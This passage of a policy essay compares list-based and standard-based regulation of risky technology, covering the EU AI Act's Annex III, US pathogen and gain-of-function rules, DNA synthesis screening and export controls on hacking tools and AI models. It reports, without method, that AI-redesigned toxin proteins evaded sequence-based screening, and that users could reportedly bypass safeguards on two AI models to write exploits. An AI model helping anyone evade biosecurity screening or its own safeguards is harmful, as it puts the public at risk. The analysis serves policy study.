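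The standards turn phrases such as "accuracy" and "risk management" into requirements an engineer can check. A provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

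The duties for the uses in Annex III will start 40 months after the Act's entry into force, even though the legislators knew about all of these uses from the beginning. The estimate of regulatory lag in the previous section counted only the time to recognise a hazard and list it. Making an entry enforceable takes additional time, which in this case is longer than the whole legislative history of the deepfake ban after the Act came into force.

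If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the starting date, it can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays unchanged. A grid controller that goes on sale in November 2027 could avoid duties that a competitor's identical product would face if it went on sale a month later. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by a later deadline.

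### Whether providers can predict their classification

A list is supposed mainly to offer predictability. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission released a draft for consultation later that year and has not finalized it. The chapter on Annex III alone is more than 140 pages long, with about fifteen pages on remote biometric identification and about two on electricity.

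The list can still work despite needing so much explanation. Most of the entries deal with decisions about people, and the examples in the Commission's draft will settle many ordinary cases. For instance, a university that wants software to sort applications by level of study can find its case in the text. But the draft also shows that words that look plain can be hard to apply. Several uses apply only when a system evaluates a "natural person", meaning a human being as opposed to a company. The Commission first explains that a sole trader counts as a natural person even in business matters. It then says that a credit-scoring system for the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. Banks that lend to sole traders may find these two statements hard to reconcile.

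appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies to adopt AI, tried the classification on real systems in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It took 106 systems that companies use in functions such as marketing, production and personnel, and applied the draft law to them. It classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk. For the other 40 per cent it could not tell. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore lie anywhere between 18 and 58 per cent, while the Commission's impact assessment had assumed 5 to 15. Critical infrastructure and employment were among the areas that caused the most doubt.

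The study resembles the inexpensive test of a rule's clarity that Diver recommended, and the result is poor for a list. But the sample was not random, the final Act contains a revised Article 6 with the four conditions for exemption, and the Commission has since issued draft guidelines. Someone should repeat the study using those guidelines. Until then, it is fair to conclude that the list gives a clear answer to many providers, including almost everyone outside the eight areas, and that a large minority of those inside them may need a lawyer.

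### The dispute over closed categories

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, makes a more fundamental criticism in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The EU describes the Act as risk-based, and Ebers agrees that it should be, but he argues that important parts of it are not. In his view, the legislators sorted AI into closed, predefined categories, relied on little empirical evidence and did not weigh a system's benefits against its risks. A truly risk-based law would regulate each system according to the likelihood and severity of harm in its particular setting. He would keep the Act, since he thinks the Commission can correct much of this through guidelines and its power to amend the annex.

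The European Commission defends the exhaustive list as a way to keep the rules targeted and to spare most systems, even in the sensitive areas, from unnecessary burdens. It also expects a given system to be classified the same way in every Member State, which would be difficult if 27 national authorities each estimated its risk. Providers need to know a system's classification before they sell it. Thousands of companies have to classify their systems, which by Kaplow's cost argument favours a rule. The fines strengthen the case for clear wording, at least for the bans, where they can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

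Much of this answers the complaint that the list is too crude, but not the complaint that it is closed. The first review supports Ebers more on that point than on the others. He hoped the Commission would use its powers to correct the categories, but it has not yet done so. It is also easier to remove a harmless system from the high-risk class than to add a dangerous one. A provider with a harmless system in a listed use can remove it on its own authority, with a written assessment and a short entry in a database. For a dangerous system with an unlisted use, the quickest remedy is a delegated act, or a new law if the use lies outside the eight areas.

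This imbalance may be tolerable for harms like unfair credit scores, because the damage from listing a use late is limited and can often be repaired, but it would be a serious defect in a carve-out for catastrophic risks. A legislature that wanted to copy Annex III's two-level design for such a carve-out should make the areas broad from the start and include some, such as biological design, in which it does not yet want to list any uses. An area with no listed uses would place no burden on developers, and it would let the regulator add the first dangerous use within months.

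## American lists of dangerous pathogens and DNA sequences

American officials have used lists for decades in biological design, an area missing from Annex III. Their lists name organisms, toxins and stretches of DNA rather than AI systems, but the officials faced the same choice between a list and a general standard. In 2026 they stopped using a list of agents for one purpose and kept it for others, so both approaches now apply to the same laboratories.

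### The select-agent list

The select-agent list contains about sixty viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that the government regards as severe threats to people, livestock or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the programme. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register, put its staff through background checks and admit inspectors. These duties depend on which agents the laboratory keeps, regardless of their intended use, so a microbiologist can usually find out in minutes whether they apply.

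The law requires the government to review and republish the list every two years. The cycle is longer in practice because the Department of Agriculture counts the two years from the end of one review to the start of the next, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2024). In the review that ended in December 2024, the government removed five agents: three species of *Brucella* (bacteria that people catch from farm animals), the African horse sickness virus and a mildew that attacks maize. The CDC (2024) decided not to add hantaviruses, which rodents carry.

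According to APHIS, the reviewers of animal and plant agents considered how each agent affects the health and market value of animals or crops, how readily it causes disease, and whether treatments exist. They also considered whether listing an agent would seriously hold back research on the disease. These criteria are broad, but only the reviewers have to apply them, so for laboratories the list is close to a rule in Kaplow's sense.

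The government can take years to add a pathogen to the list. SARS spread around the world in 2003, but the government didn't add its virus until 2012. Officials can act quickly when they are worried enough. In November 2021, the CDC listed certain laboratory hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses through an interim rule that took effect immediately.

### From fifteen agents to expected outcomes

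The select-agent list mainly controls who holds a pathogen and is less useful against an experiment that makes an unlisted microbe more dangerous. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the rules on such experiments to papers published in 2012, which reported that researchers had made a highly virulent but poorly transmissible pathogen spread more easily.

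That March the government introduced regular reviews of the research it paid for. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied to "certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins". "Dual use" means that someone could misapply the results to do harm. A project came under review if it used one of fifteen named agents and was likely to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent resistant to treatment. Reviewers then judged whether the results could be misused to pose a significant threat. The policy thus combined a list for selecting projects with a general standard for deciding what to do about them, as suggested for AI in the first section.

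The weak part of the 2012 policy was its list of fifteen agents, which included no coronaviruses. When officials became concerned about experiments with SARS and MERS, they had to pause the funding by a separate decision in 2014. In 2017 they issued further guidance for enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic, whether or not they were on the list. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* reviewed the 2012 and 2017 policies and still found "substantial gaps". In 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended extending the reviews beyond the fifteen agents.

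The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) relied largely on general criteria rather than a list of named pathogens. According to Virginia Tech's guide for its researchers, *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, Category 1 combined a broad set of agents with a list of experimental outcomes. The agents included those in Risk Groups 3 and 4, the two highest grades on a scale laboratories use to rank microbes by danger. A project was potentially in Category 1 if it used one of the agents and one of the outcomes was "reasonably anticipated". A newly discovered virus could therefore come under the policy as soon as scientists placed it in Risk Group 3 or 4, without an amendment. Category 2 covered work expected to produce an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

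| Policy | Agents covered | What brings a project in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named agents and toxins | One of seven listed effects | Review and measures to reduce the risk |
| 2024 | Broad classes of agents, including Risk Groups 3 and 4; potential pandemic pathogens | Outcomes that researchers can reasonably anticipate | Review before funding, stricter for Category 2 |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | One of seven outcomes, if it could have serious consequences for society | Funding ban, or independent review in less certain cases |

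### The order of May 2025 and its replacement policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had already prepared to comply. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The White House's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), concerned "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House complained that earlier policies lacked enforcement, transparency and oversight from the top, and attributed COVID-19 to a probable laboratory accident, which many scientists dispute. Neither complaint was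 about lists, but the order told officials to "clearly define the scope of covered research".

Officials had 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to issue a replacement policy. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that month that the deadlines had passed without one. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, ten and a half months after the deadline.

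The government describes the new policy as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". This is only half right. The seven outcomes in the new definition repeat the seven effects of the 2012 policy almost word for word:

- more harmful consequences
- weaker immunity or vaccines
- resistance to treatment, or evasion of detection
- greater stability or spread
- a change in which hosts or tissues the agent infects
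- a more susceptible host population
- the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent

The policy replaces the list of agents with a general standard, which is whether the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The definition gives examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The policy also bans funding for life-science research abroad that involves countries, institutions or people on a new list of "entities of concern", which officials must update at least once a year. It does not change the select-agent rules.

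The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, presented the change as a protective measure. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he stressed that the government had explicitly prohibited such research for the first time. The prohibition applies only to federally funded research, but institutions that receive any federal money must also report relevant work funded by others.

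The policy required agencies to set up an independent review board by 18 October 2026 and to issue guidance by 17 November, a 120-day deadline. However, its introduction gives agencies 180 days for what appears to be the same guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. The suspension that began under the 2025 order continues until both the board and the guidance are in place. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the suspension covers the projects NIH flagged in June 2025.

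### Whether a laboratory can tell what it may do

Under the 2012 policy, researchers in most cases only had to check a short list. Institutions must now evaluate all their life-science research, including work nobody had thought risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

Under the policy, the government won't fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome with serious consequences. If the research "could potentially result in" one, the government may fund it after the independent board has reviewed it. The policy explains "potential" as a likelihood that experts would call non-trivial, but does not define "substantial". Whether an experiment can be funded therefore depends on whether its risk is substantial or only non-trivial. The American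 Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the distinction "ambiguous as written".

Scientists who want stricter controls share this worry. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, has argued for years that the government should restrict the riskiest experiments. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that he cautiously supported the 2025 order, while other experts called its wording vague and overly broad. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes his view that officials could implement the finished policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist who works on biosecurity, told Reardon that she thought the policy was intended to discourage all infectious disease research.

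The research already on hold suggests over-inclusion. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody studies that did not directly involve a pathogen also had to stop.

Suppose a team studies how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug. The team expects to see resistance to treatment, which is one of the seven outcomes, so whether the ban applies depends on the consequences for society. An escape from one laboratory would probably not overwhelm the hospitals, but the test is only whether the research "could" have such an effect. If the team guesses wrong, it may lose its current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Officials suspended the 40 projects before they had defined "societal consequences", so the agencies may lift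 many of the suspensions. Even then, researchers will have lost more than a year on work that a list of agents might not have restricted.

The policy is harder to evade because a scientist can't escape it by choosing an unlisted relative of a listed virus. Someone could still play down what an experiment is likely to do, but every applicant must state in writing whether the proposed work meets the definition, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. The EU's register of exemptions contains no such denials. A carve-out for AI could easily copy this by requiring developers above some modest size to file a one-page denial that an official might later check.

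### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order genes from companies that make DNA from a sequence the customer sends as a text file. Many of these companies compare each order with known sequences of concern and investigate the customer if they find a match. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how this screening grew from a voluntary practice into government policy. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) directed scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen.

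The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, before 13 October 2026, the framework treated a sequence as "of concern" if its best match was a sequence from a regulated agent. It used existing lists of these agents: the select-agent list for domestic orders, and both that list and the export-control list for foreign orders. The screening therefore had the same gaps as those lists, and delays in amending them also delayed changes to the screening.

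Matching by resemblance also flags harmless orders, because dangerous and harmless microbes share many genes. The framework exempted sequences identical to ones in an unregulated organism. In September 2024 OSTP added that suppliers did not have to check the customer when a matching sequence posed no known risk.

It was harder to keep the lists from missing dangerous sequences. A gene from an unregulated organism can contribute to disease when someone moves it into a different one. In a 2023 Federal Register notice, health officials gave this as a reason for revising their 2010 guidance. The 2024 framework therefore had a second stage, starting on 13 October 2026, in which suppliers were to examine stretches of 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) instead of 200. Under a catch-all clause, they were also to "make efforts" to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or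 toxicity, even if these didn't come from a regulated agent.

Suppliers needed to know how to apply the clause. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the test would shift from what a sequence resembles to what it does, and that the promised guidance had not appeared. Officials had some criteria they might use to designate further sequences, such as the evidence that a sequence causes harm and how easily someone could misuse it. A supplier that handles thousands of orders a day can't debate the science of each one, so it needs software with either a database or a reliable way to predict what a sequence does.

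The May 2025 order had also required a revised framework by 3 August 2025. The government published its new screening policy only in the autumn of 2026, after Ram's article. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative calls the system workable for federally funded science but points out that it covers no one else. A law could extend the duty to everyone else, though Hopkins warns of gridlock in Congress.

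### Redesigned proteins and the screening software

By then, a study led by Microsoft scientists had tested how well screening by resemblance could detect known dangerous proteins that had been redesigned with AI on a computer. The study, Wittmann and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), appeared in *Science*. According to heise online's *Study*, the researchers produced more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four commercial screening systems.

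Thousands of the variants passed undetected. The researchers then worked with the makers of the systems to update them. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial, the updated systems caught 97 per cent of the sequences judged most dangerous. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first counts variants of every kind and the second covers only the most dangerous group, but the improvement is still large.

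The original proteins were all known, listed hazards. The software missed the variants because it recognised proteins by their sequence, while the danger lies in what a protein does once folded. Two proteins with quite different sequences can have the same function. A design model can therefore change a listed protein's sequence enough to escape detection while keeping its hazardous function, much as chemists alter a drug slightly to escape a drug schedule. With such a tool, evasion by reframing can even be unintentional, since someone who asks for a more stable version of a protein may get one that the software no longer recognises.

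The update made the software better at recognising altered versions of known proteins, but it added no new hazard to the list. Harmful proteins unlike any known one would be a different problem, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered predicting them a significant future challenge. The update was unusually quick because a few companies could change their software without waiting for a legislature. Amending the select-agent list would not have helped, since the original proteins were already known.

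The study can't show how dangerous the undetected variants were, because they were computer predictions and the researchers did not establish that the resulting proteins would be harmful. Redesign can easily ruin a protein. If most of the undetected variants would do nothing in a living body, even a perfect test of function would have passed those variants. The researchers sensibly concentrated on the variants most likely to work, but they had to predict which ones those were. The study is therefore good evidence that resemblance is an unreliable way to identify redesigned proteins, but much weaker evidence about the chance of an attack.

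*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening for function directly. It argues that although the number of possible proteins is vast, the ones that work must obey physical and chemical constraints, which software can learn. Screening would begin with toxins, the most tractable case, and later move on to more complicated functions of pathogens. This is a research programme, and a regulator could not yet replace the lists with it.

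### The protein-design model under each test

Suppose the developer of the protein-design model from the first section trained it on a broad collection of natural proteins so it could design enzymes and vaccines.

The select-agent rules clearly do not apply to this developer, because it holds no pathogen or toxin. A drafter could adapt the list to AI by covering any model built for work on a listed agent, and the developer could check that just as easily. But the rule would still not cover this developer's model, even though the model might be able to redesign a listed toxin on request. A developer who did work on listed agents could also avoid the rule by training on their harmless relatives. The list is predictable here, but it wrongly bases coverage on the agents a model was built to work on rather than on what the model can do.

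The test of function is whether the model can design proteins that do something dangerous. This is the right test, but the developer may not be able to apply it. Prediction software gives only an estimate. A firmer answer would require making some of the proteins, and testing whether a redesigned toxin is more potent could itself count as dangerous gain-of-function research under the 2026 policy. The wording of the function also matters. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that bind to the surface of influenza and COVID-19 viruses and might become treatments. A clause on "proteins that interact with pandemic viruses" would cover these, while a clause on "proteins that increase the harm a virus does" would need an expert to apply it.

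The 2026 policy mostly avoids the problem. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if the research designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern. The policy applies when a laboratory proposes to make an agent that resulted from such work. An interagency group will monitor AI in biology, but the policy gives it no licensing power. Although the government replaced its list of agents with a test based on consequences, it did not restrict the AI models used to design agents.

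Checking DNA orders has some advantages. A company that receives an order has to assess only one sequence and one customer, while a regulator reviewing a model has to anticipate everything its users might request. Screening orders also leaves the university enzyme laboratory free to build whatever model it likes. But it can replace a carve-out only if it covers nearly all buyers and can recognise a dangerous function in an unfamiliar sequence. At the end of 2026, the federal rules do not cover privately funded buyers, and screening software is still far better at detecting resemblance to known sequences than at identifying function.

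## Export controls on hacking tools and AI model weights

The export-control list that DNA suppliers consulted for foreign orders covers machine tools, lasers, computers and software as well as pathogens. These are "dual-use" goods, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Governments have long combined a technical list of such goods with a general clause for those the list omits. Since 2013 they have tried to write entries for hacking tools and, briefly, for AI models.

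### Numbered entries and a catch-all clause

Many of the entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees which arms and dual-use goods its members will control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) describes the procedure, in which members revise the lists every year and approve changes by consensus at a meeting in December. The group has no power over exporters, so each state must put the agreed entries into its own law.

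American law gives each entry a code. In 4D004, the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. An A would mean equipment, and an E would mean technology (know-how). Many entries depend on a measurable quantity. For instance, the Wassenaar Arrangement's summary of its 2013 changes lists an increase in one computer threshold from 3 to 8 weighted teraflops, a measure of computing speed. A manufacturer can look up the figure for its product and know whether it needs a licence.

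An exporter usually doesn't need a licence for goods that fit no entry on the list, unless a catch-all clause applies. Part 744 of the American regulations requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows that they are going to a prohibited use, such as making chemical weapons, or to a prohibited user. It also requires one when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system, tells the exporter that it needs one. EU law has a similar clause, which since 2021 has also covered digital surveillance tools. These clauses can apply to any product, but only for the uses and users that the regulations name.

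### The entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added entries on "intrusion software". According to Just Security, the drafters wanted to restrict surveillance products such as FinFisher, spyware that its maker's parent company marketed to secret police agencies. They tried to distinguish these products from exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program.

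Software has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. It must also extract data, alter data, or change a program's normal execution so that it runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and a few other products.

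The entries control equipment and software specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it, and the technology required to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. They therefore cover the console a police officer uses to operate a program on a victim's phone, but not the program. Leaving the program uncontrolled makes sense because people who study malicious software have to send each other samples. However, the control on technology undid much of this benefit, because explaining to a software company how an intruder could exploit its product takes much the same know-how as writing the exploit.

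### The American draft and the repair

In May 2015, BIS published a draft rule based on a broad reading of the entries. It covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to break into their own networks and find weak points, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials would have refused licences by default for tools that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export.

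Under the draft rule, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to show the company how the attack worked. A multinational under attack might have needed one before its security staff in two countries could share their findings. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) records 264 comments. After loud protests from the technology industry, the government did not put the draft into force and instead went back to the other Wassenaar members.

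Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement narrowed the text in stages. A Wassenaar presentation on changes up to 2016 shows "operation" and "communication" replaced by "command and control", a term closer to what a spyware console does. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The United States adopted the revised entries in October 2021, together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then delayed the start by 45 days, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022).

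| Date | Step | Time since the entry |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Wassenaar members agree the entry | – |
| May 2015 | American draft rule | 1 year 5 months |
| December 2017 | Members exempt disclosure and incident response | 4 years |
| October 2021 | American rule published | 7 years 10 months |
| 7 March 2022 | American rule takes effect | 8 years 3 months |

Fixing the international wording therefore took four years, and American exporters waited more than eight years for a working rule. The EU had adopted the original wording at the end of 2014, so European researchers had to work under it while the negotiators fixed it. The members had already listed the hazard and spent the time removing harmless conduct from the entry. The earlier estimate of hazards waiting to be listed does not include this kind of delay.

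### Attack and defence with the same tools

Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, traced the problem to the drafters' attempt to define a dangerous capability by its technical features alone, so that nobody would have to judge intent. Bratus saw the appeal of this approach, which is established in export control, but argued that it fails for software.

The example of a penetration tester supports him. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may run the same program against the same machine. The difference is whether the machine's owner agreed, and examining the program won't reveal that. This is why the first section's entry on "offensive cyber operations" was hard to word, whether by purpose or by subject matter. Rules that name cyber offence as a risk of AI models, such as OpenAI's risk categories and the EU's Code of Practice, have the same problem.

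The revised rule makes intent relevant again through its exceptions. An engineer who explains a flaw to the company responsible for fixing it needs no licence, though the same explanation sent to a spyware firm might. Exporters also lose the ACE exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will use the product on a computer system without its owner's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) presented ACE as authorising exports to most destinations. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) agreed about the destinations but argued that the exception was limited to a narrow subset of transactions because it was "highly fact-specific".

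An exporter has to classify the product, identify the customer and judge what the customer will do. This burden is reasonable for keeping spyware from secret police, but it means the entry no longer has the main advantage of a list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published answers to common questions, including whether know-how for developing intrusion software is still controlled when someone sends it to report a flaw.

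### A list that any member can block

Reaching consensus was slow even when the members broadly agreed. Since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022, the group has found it much harder to adopt significant new entries. The consensus rule works badly when an addition is meant to restrict a member, because that member can veto it.

Other members have responded by adding entries to their national lists without waiting for Wassenaar. The encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands adopted the same restrictions on quantum computers in quick succession and gave few explanations. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers and some other technologies to the EU's own list by delegated act, a quick procedure it can also use for Annex III of the AI Act. Separate lists keep most of the predictability of a common list if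 governments copy one another's entries exactly, but otherwise exporters have to check each country's text.

### A numerical threshold for model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created entry 4E091 for model weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training and that are needed to run a copy. Exporting them to any country would require a licence, subject to exceptions for trusted companies and low-risk destinations. The rule did not restrict customers who use a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

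Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) sets out the threshold. The entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including any later fine-tuning. It excluded:

- weights that the developer had published
- closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest model with published weights
- closed models built on published weights, if the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or a tenth of the training total, whichever was higher

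BIS believed that no existing model met the test.

This entry is far more predictable than the one on intrusion software, because a developer can count its own operations and can't avoid the entry by changing how it markets the model. Whenever someone publishes a larger model, the second exclusion also removes smaller closed models from the entry, without any official having to act. This makes sense for export control, since there is little point in withholding what a foreign army can already download. It would be perverse in a carve-out for catastrophic risk, because publishing a dangerous model would exempt both that model and its smaller closed rivals from the rule.

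Like Aguirre's cap on computing power, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not cover dangerous narrow systems. BIS justified the rule partly by the risk that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons, but a specialised model trained with far fewer operations might do that.

Nobody learned how the entry worked in practice. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it in a rule on advanced chips released on 16 November 2026.

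### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government restricted two AI models without using a list entry. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays reports that another company had warned officials that users could get around the safeguards and use the models' full ability to find zero-day flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic said that it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

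A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that none of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

The letter relied partly on the catch-all clause for military intelligence, which the regulations tie to particular countries such as China and Russia, but the Commerce Department applied it worldwide. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mondaq accepts that the risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.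 A customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its powers.

The letter covered the models within days of their release, while the list's entry for intrusion software took years to become usable. But nobody could have predicted the letter from the regulations, and for 19 days it also cut off Americans' access to Fable, which they had every right to use.

### What an exporter has to know

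The catch-all can apply because of a letter or because of what the exporter knows. American export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge; otherwise, a company could protect itself by asking no questions.

The chip rule of November 2026 goes further by requiring a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips by an estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Lawyers differ on how much it proves if a data centre withholds information about its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the law then presumes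 that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

Exporters complain most sharply that BIS has reinterpreted its rules retroactively. Since 2023 the regulations had restricted chips "for an entity" based in China, and many companies thought those words did not cover renting out computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. BIS now maintains that they covered at least some of these arrangements from the start. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as the discovery of a ban that had been there all along. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations. The complaint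 is justified, because officials changed the answer for transactions that companies had already completed, which goes beyond the doubt that a catch-all clause always leaves about new products.

### The vulnerability finder under the entry and the catch-all

Suppose an American company wants to sell the vulnerability finder from the first section abroad. Whether the entry on intrusion software applies depends on the kind of proof the finder writes. If the proof only makes a program crash, it isn't intrusion software. If it breaks out of a sandbox and runs instructions supplied from outside, it probably is, and the finder is then arguably software specially designed for the "generation" of intrusion software. The license exception ACE would cover a sale to an ordinary private company in Germany, but might not cover one to a government agency in a less trusted country.

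The seller could avoid the entry's controls by shipping a version that stops at the crash and letting customers add the last step, or by publishing the code, since American export rules generally do not apply to published software. A general-purpose model that writes better exploits than the finder may also fall outside the entry, because nobody specially designed it for that task. This gap may help explain why the Commerce Department used other powers for Mythos.

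Under the catch-all, the seller needs a licence if it knows that a buyer is acting for an organisation such as Chinese military intelligence. It can check a few large customers, but would learn little about thousands of online subscribers. Without such knowledge, it may sell freely until it receives a letter, and according to Mondaq, any company with a cloud tool for finding software flaws could receive one. Neither provision stops the company from building the tool or selling it to Americans in the United States. A carve-out that regulates development would need a trigger that applies before export.

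Mondaq suggests making the letters more predictable by having BIS publish the technical features that concern it, once it has identified them, under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no permanent entry yet. Entries there lapse after a year unless officials renew them or move them to the main list. A carve-out for AI could go further and let the regulator restrict an unlisted system by letter, but only for a few months unless it publishes an entry explaining the problem to other developers.

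## The US government's presumed list of high-impact AI

Since 2024 the US government has applied a rebuttable presumption to the AI that its own agencies run. Stricter duties apply to anything on a list until someone explains in writing why they should not. This differs from a restriction by letter, which leaves an unlisted system free until an official objects.

The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, let the people it affects appeal. They must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet these requirements. The rules exclude national security systems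 and most research.

### A definition, a list and a written exception

AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The definition names six areas, including civil rights, access to housing and credit, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure. On its own, the definition would be a general standard, and agencies would have to judge every AI system against it.

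OMB therefore added fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include:

- safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure or government facilities
- the design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents
- the diagnosis and treatment of patients
- police assessments of the risk that individuals pose
- decisions about federal loans and benefits, including the detection of fraud
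- federal hiring, pay and dismissal

The list is not exhaustive. Whether a use is high-impact depends on the definition, so an unlisted use can qualify and a listed one can be found not to. When an agency decides that a listed use is not high-impact, "an appropriate agency official" must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision with the justification. The decision doesn't need prior approval from anyone outside the agency, but the Chief AI Officer can reverse it at any time.

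Agencies can also waive one of the precautions for a use that stays in the high-impact class. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant such a waiver, although a less senior official can declare that none of the precautions apply. The Chief AI Officer must first complete a written risk assessment and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

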